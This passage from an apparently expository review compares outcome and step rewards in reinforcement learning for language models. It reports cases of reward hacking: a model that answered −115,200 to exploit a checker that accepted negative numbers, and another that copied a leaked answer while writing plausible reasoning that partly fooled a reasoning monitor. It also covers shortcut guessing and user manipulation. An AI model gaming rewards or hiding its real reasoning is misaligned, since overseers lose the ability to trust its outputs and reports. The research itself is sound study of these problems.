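The language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards when given the tasks as text. Wu and colleagues caution that their tasks are small and their scoring rules are hand-written, so the results do not show that training would work despite the errors of a learned process reward model.

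### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward function. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested such functions mainly on small neural networks that move through grid worlds. The reward code could keep a record of each episode, so it could give a milestone bonus only once. But the rewards did not have to be potential-based, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the rewards are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

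In one task, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated reward function added 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. At the training discount factor of 0.99, endless forward steps would be worth 2, while reaching the goal earns at most 1.

Wang and colleagues also let the language model revise its function after short training runs, using the results and warnings about common faults. The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

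| Task | No added reward | First version | Revised version | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Added rewards helped most in tasks where the agent almost never reached the goal without them. In LavaGap, where the agent often succeeded without added rewards, the generated rewards lowered its success rate.

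The benefit of revision itself is less certain, because the first version came from a prompt with less guidance. When both versions had the same instructions, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable gain across three language models and two tasks.

One warning applied when the average return was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeeded. Removing it raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100% in a test with three runs per setting, which suggests the warning had led the language model to change useful rewards. Milestone bonuses can produce high returns with few successes while an agent is still learning the early parts of a task. Potential-based rewards would make the warning more reliable, because without discounting they add nothing to the total return of a failed episode if the potential is zero at both the start and the end.

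## Should the outcome-optimal policy be preserved at all?

An invariant step reward preserves whatever is optimal under the outcome reward, including a lucky guess. Suppose the model in the running example can also write a fifth response, E, which sets the problem up correctly and then guesses the right answer. A good PRM scores E's two steps 0.9 and 0.2. The outcome reward for E is 1, the same as for the sound solutions A and B, and potential-based shaping keeps the three tied.

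Potential-based shaping also preserves an optimal policy that exploits faults in the answer checker. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced such faults, including a checker in one set of runs that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. When asked how many ways seven books can be arranged on a shelf under certain rules, a trained model calculated 115,200 and answered −115,200. The correct answer is 48, but the response earned the full reward and would have remained optimal with potential-based shaping. Unplanned faults do harm too. In one PURE run, the checker accepted long, repetitive responses.

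### Means to an answer, or part of the goal?

Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards should serve only to help the model reach correct final answers more often. They don't think these rewards should mainly measure whether steps are mathematically correct or relevant, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer. Forbes and colleagues call optimising the verifiable reward "our ultimate goal". If that is the goal, a step reward that changes the optimal policy is flawed and should be corrected.

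The opposite view goes back to Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, and to Lightman and colleagues. They value sound reasoning for its own sake, since a student, for example, needs an explanation as well as an answer. Uesato and colleagues also argue, on safety grounds, that an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, an action earns no extra reward if it later changes their preferences.

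Lightman and colleagues also argue that this safety does not reduce performance. They used reward models to pick the best of 100 solutions to recent science and mathematics exam questions. A PRM picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. They tested only selection, so it remained open whether rewarding sound steps in training would reduce performance.

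The two views conflict less than they seem to. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere, so much of the disagreement is about whether checking the final answer measures success completely.

### How often is a correct answer unsound?

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had human raters look for mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer to school-level word problems. A 70-billion-parameter model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of its answers wrong, about as many as a model trained to imitate human solutions (22.3%). But 19.8% of its correct answers came with a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% for the imitating model. One solution doubled a daily total because "there are 2 days in a day". The estimates are rough, since the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to see an error and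 31.7% if one was enough. In the study's best system, 3.4% of correct answers came with a reasoning error.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured a related fault in eleven much newer models. They count a solution as a shortcut if it uses a guess, a search or a remembered formula in place of the step the problem is meant to test. A panel of three language models flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Among answers marked correct, GPT-4.1 had the highest flagged share, at 44.1%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%.

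Ren and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of clean solutions. The lowest rates are less certain, since false alarms matter more when shortcuts are rare. The procedure also favoured Gemini. Because no model judged its own solutions, flagging one of Gemini's required votes from both remaining judges instead of two out of three.

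### Do outcome rewards cause the shortcuts?

Ren and colleagues conjecture that outcome rewards encourage guessing, because a guess that might be right always has a higher expected reward than giving up, but they claim no causal evidence. Their results across successive model versions are mixed. The flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% for GPT models and from 20.7% to 13.4% for Gemini models, while for Claude Opus it fell to 20.4% and then rose to 35.2%.

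In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison. They first taught models to write their reasoning in a fixed format, so that a program could extract and check each claim. They then trained the models with either outcome rewards alone or a weighted sum of outcome and step rewards. The step reward is a weighted average of the scores for different kinds of claim, so its size is limited. The table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B on school-level word problems.

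| Training | Correct answers | Correct arithmetic claims | Answer matches the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format training only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Then outcome rewards | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Then outcome and step rewards | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Outcome rewards improved the answers but weakened the link between reasoning and answer. They did not harm the arithmetic, contrary to the paper's abstract. This link weakened more in chess, where a model rated several moves and then chose one. After outcome training, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 chose the move it had itself rated best in 31.2% of positions, down from 97.8%. Step rewards brought this back to 98.5%, and the model found the best move about as often as before (54.5% against 54.1%).

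The step rewards targeted nearly the same qualities that these tests measure, so improvement on the tests is unsurprising. Three language-model judges that did not use the reward's own checks also scored the chess reasoning of the Qwen3-8B model trained with step rewards higher, at 3.42 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for another model with equal accuracy. But the other model had not received the format training, which may explain part of the gap.

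*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how outcome training can reinforce solutions that jump to a correct result without any valid derivation. When an outcome-trained model had to answer without writing any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems on which it had made such jumps, compared with 63% of the problems on which its reasoning had other flaws. This suggests that the model often remembered the answer.

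Mang and colleagues then trained with a score for the whole solution, based on a rubric for each problem. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound and correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Their figures imply that the share with at least one correct answer, sound or not, also rose, from about 58% to 84%.

### Replies from each side

Those who see step rewards only as a means can reply that outcome training already favours sound reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues this and introduces a metric, CoT-Pass@K, to measure the effect. The argument is plausible wherever sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, because it then earns more reward on average. This advantage can disappear on very hard problems. Figures from Ren and colleagues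 imply that Claude Opus 4.7 was correct in about 43% of its flagged solutions and 42% of its clean ones. The two groups came from different mixes of problems, but the similar rates give little reason to expect an outcome reward to favour the clean solutions.

A better reply is to fix the outcome reward. When a proof assistant such as Lean checks a whole proof, the proof itself is the outcome, so a guess earns nothing. This also avoids having to judge which methods are legitimate, which is hard. In one problem that Ren and colleagues discuss, the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found the primes. They count this as a shortcut because the search replaced the intended number theory. But an integer has only one prime factorisation, so checking that the six primes multiply to the given number proves the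 answer. A reward that penalised this solution would train the model away from a valid method.

The written steps may also not be the reasoning that produced the answer, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and the model learned to copy it while writing ordinary-looking reasoning. A 72-billion-parameter monitor that read this reasoning reached an F1 score of only about 0.7 at spotting the copied answers. Another method, which cut the reasoning short to see how early the model could give the rewarded answer, reached nearly 1.0. A step reward based on the same text as the monitor could also miss copied answers.

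Those who value sound reasoning for its own sake can reply that repairing an outcome reward removes only the faults that someone has noticed. Uesato and colleagues make this point about agents that tamper with their own feedback. They also expect outcome rewards to look better in mathematics than elsewhere, because a mistake in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, whereas manipulating a user can raise reported satisfaction. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have anything like the proof checker Lean.

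### Making sound reasoning part of the objective

Invariance is the wrong test for a designer who wants the optimum to change. Senses (a) and (b) require the guess E to tie with A. Sense (c) allows a preference for A, but it requires E to beat the empty remark D when the model cannot write a sound solution. A designer who would rather have no answer than a guess must therefore reject sense (c) too.

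Such a goal can take at least three forms:

- A weighted sum adds α times the lowest step score to the outcome reward.
- A gate pays the outcome reward only if every step scores at least 0.5.
- A constraint forbids any response with a step below 0.5 and chooses the highest outcome reward among the rest.

Kim and colleagues also use a weighted sum, but theirs does not include the lowest score. Ren and colleagues' "derivation-adjusted accuracy" is a gate because it counts only answers that are both correct and free of shortcuts. The table shows which responses each form makes optimal. In the last column, all five responses are available, but the PRM wrongly gives 0.4 to a sound step that both A and B need.

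| Objective | All five available | Only C, D and E available | PRM underrates a sound step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | A, B, E | E | A, B, E |
| Weighted sum, α = 1 | B | E | A, B |
| Weighted sum, α = 2 | B | D | D |
| Gate | A, B | C, D, E | C, D, E and both correct solutions |
| Constraint | A, B | D | D |

Under all three forms, the guess is not optimal when the model can write a sound solution. When it cannot, the better option under the weighted sum switches between guessing and giving no answer at an α of about 1.33. Under the gate, the two are equally good, and under the constraint, giving no answer is always better.

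The last column shows that when step scores are part of the objective, a scoring error can make an empty remark the best response to a problem that the model can solve. The error would cancel if the scores served instead as a potential that ends at zero. The opposite error matters as much, because if the PRM gave E's guess 0.9, the guess would be optimal again under all three forms.

The scores therefore have to stay accurate on whatever the trained model learns to write. The PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues tested did not. The scores also have to measure the right quality. When Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on correct answers, it flagged 53% of the honest solutions for small slips and passed 15% of the shortcuts, since a shortcut such as a well-executed search may contain no wrong step.

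A constraint can also eliminate some sound answers. Ren and colleagues tested a similar constraint without training, by telling three models to derive their answers properly or decline. Under the strictest instruction, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. On olympiad-level mathematics, a milder instruction raised that share from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some models could find a proper derivation when told to.

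A constraint on the average score would be easier to satisfy, but a policy can meet it while still often writing low-scoring responses. Suppose the model can write only C, D and E, and the lowest step score, averaged over its responses, must be at least 0.5. The best policy then guesses (E) 60% of the time and writes the empty remark (D) the other 40%, because D's score of 0.95 makes up for E's 0.2.
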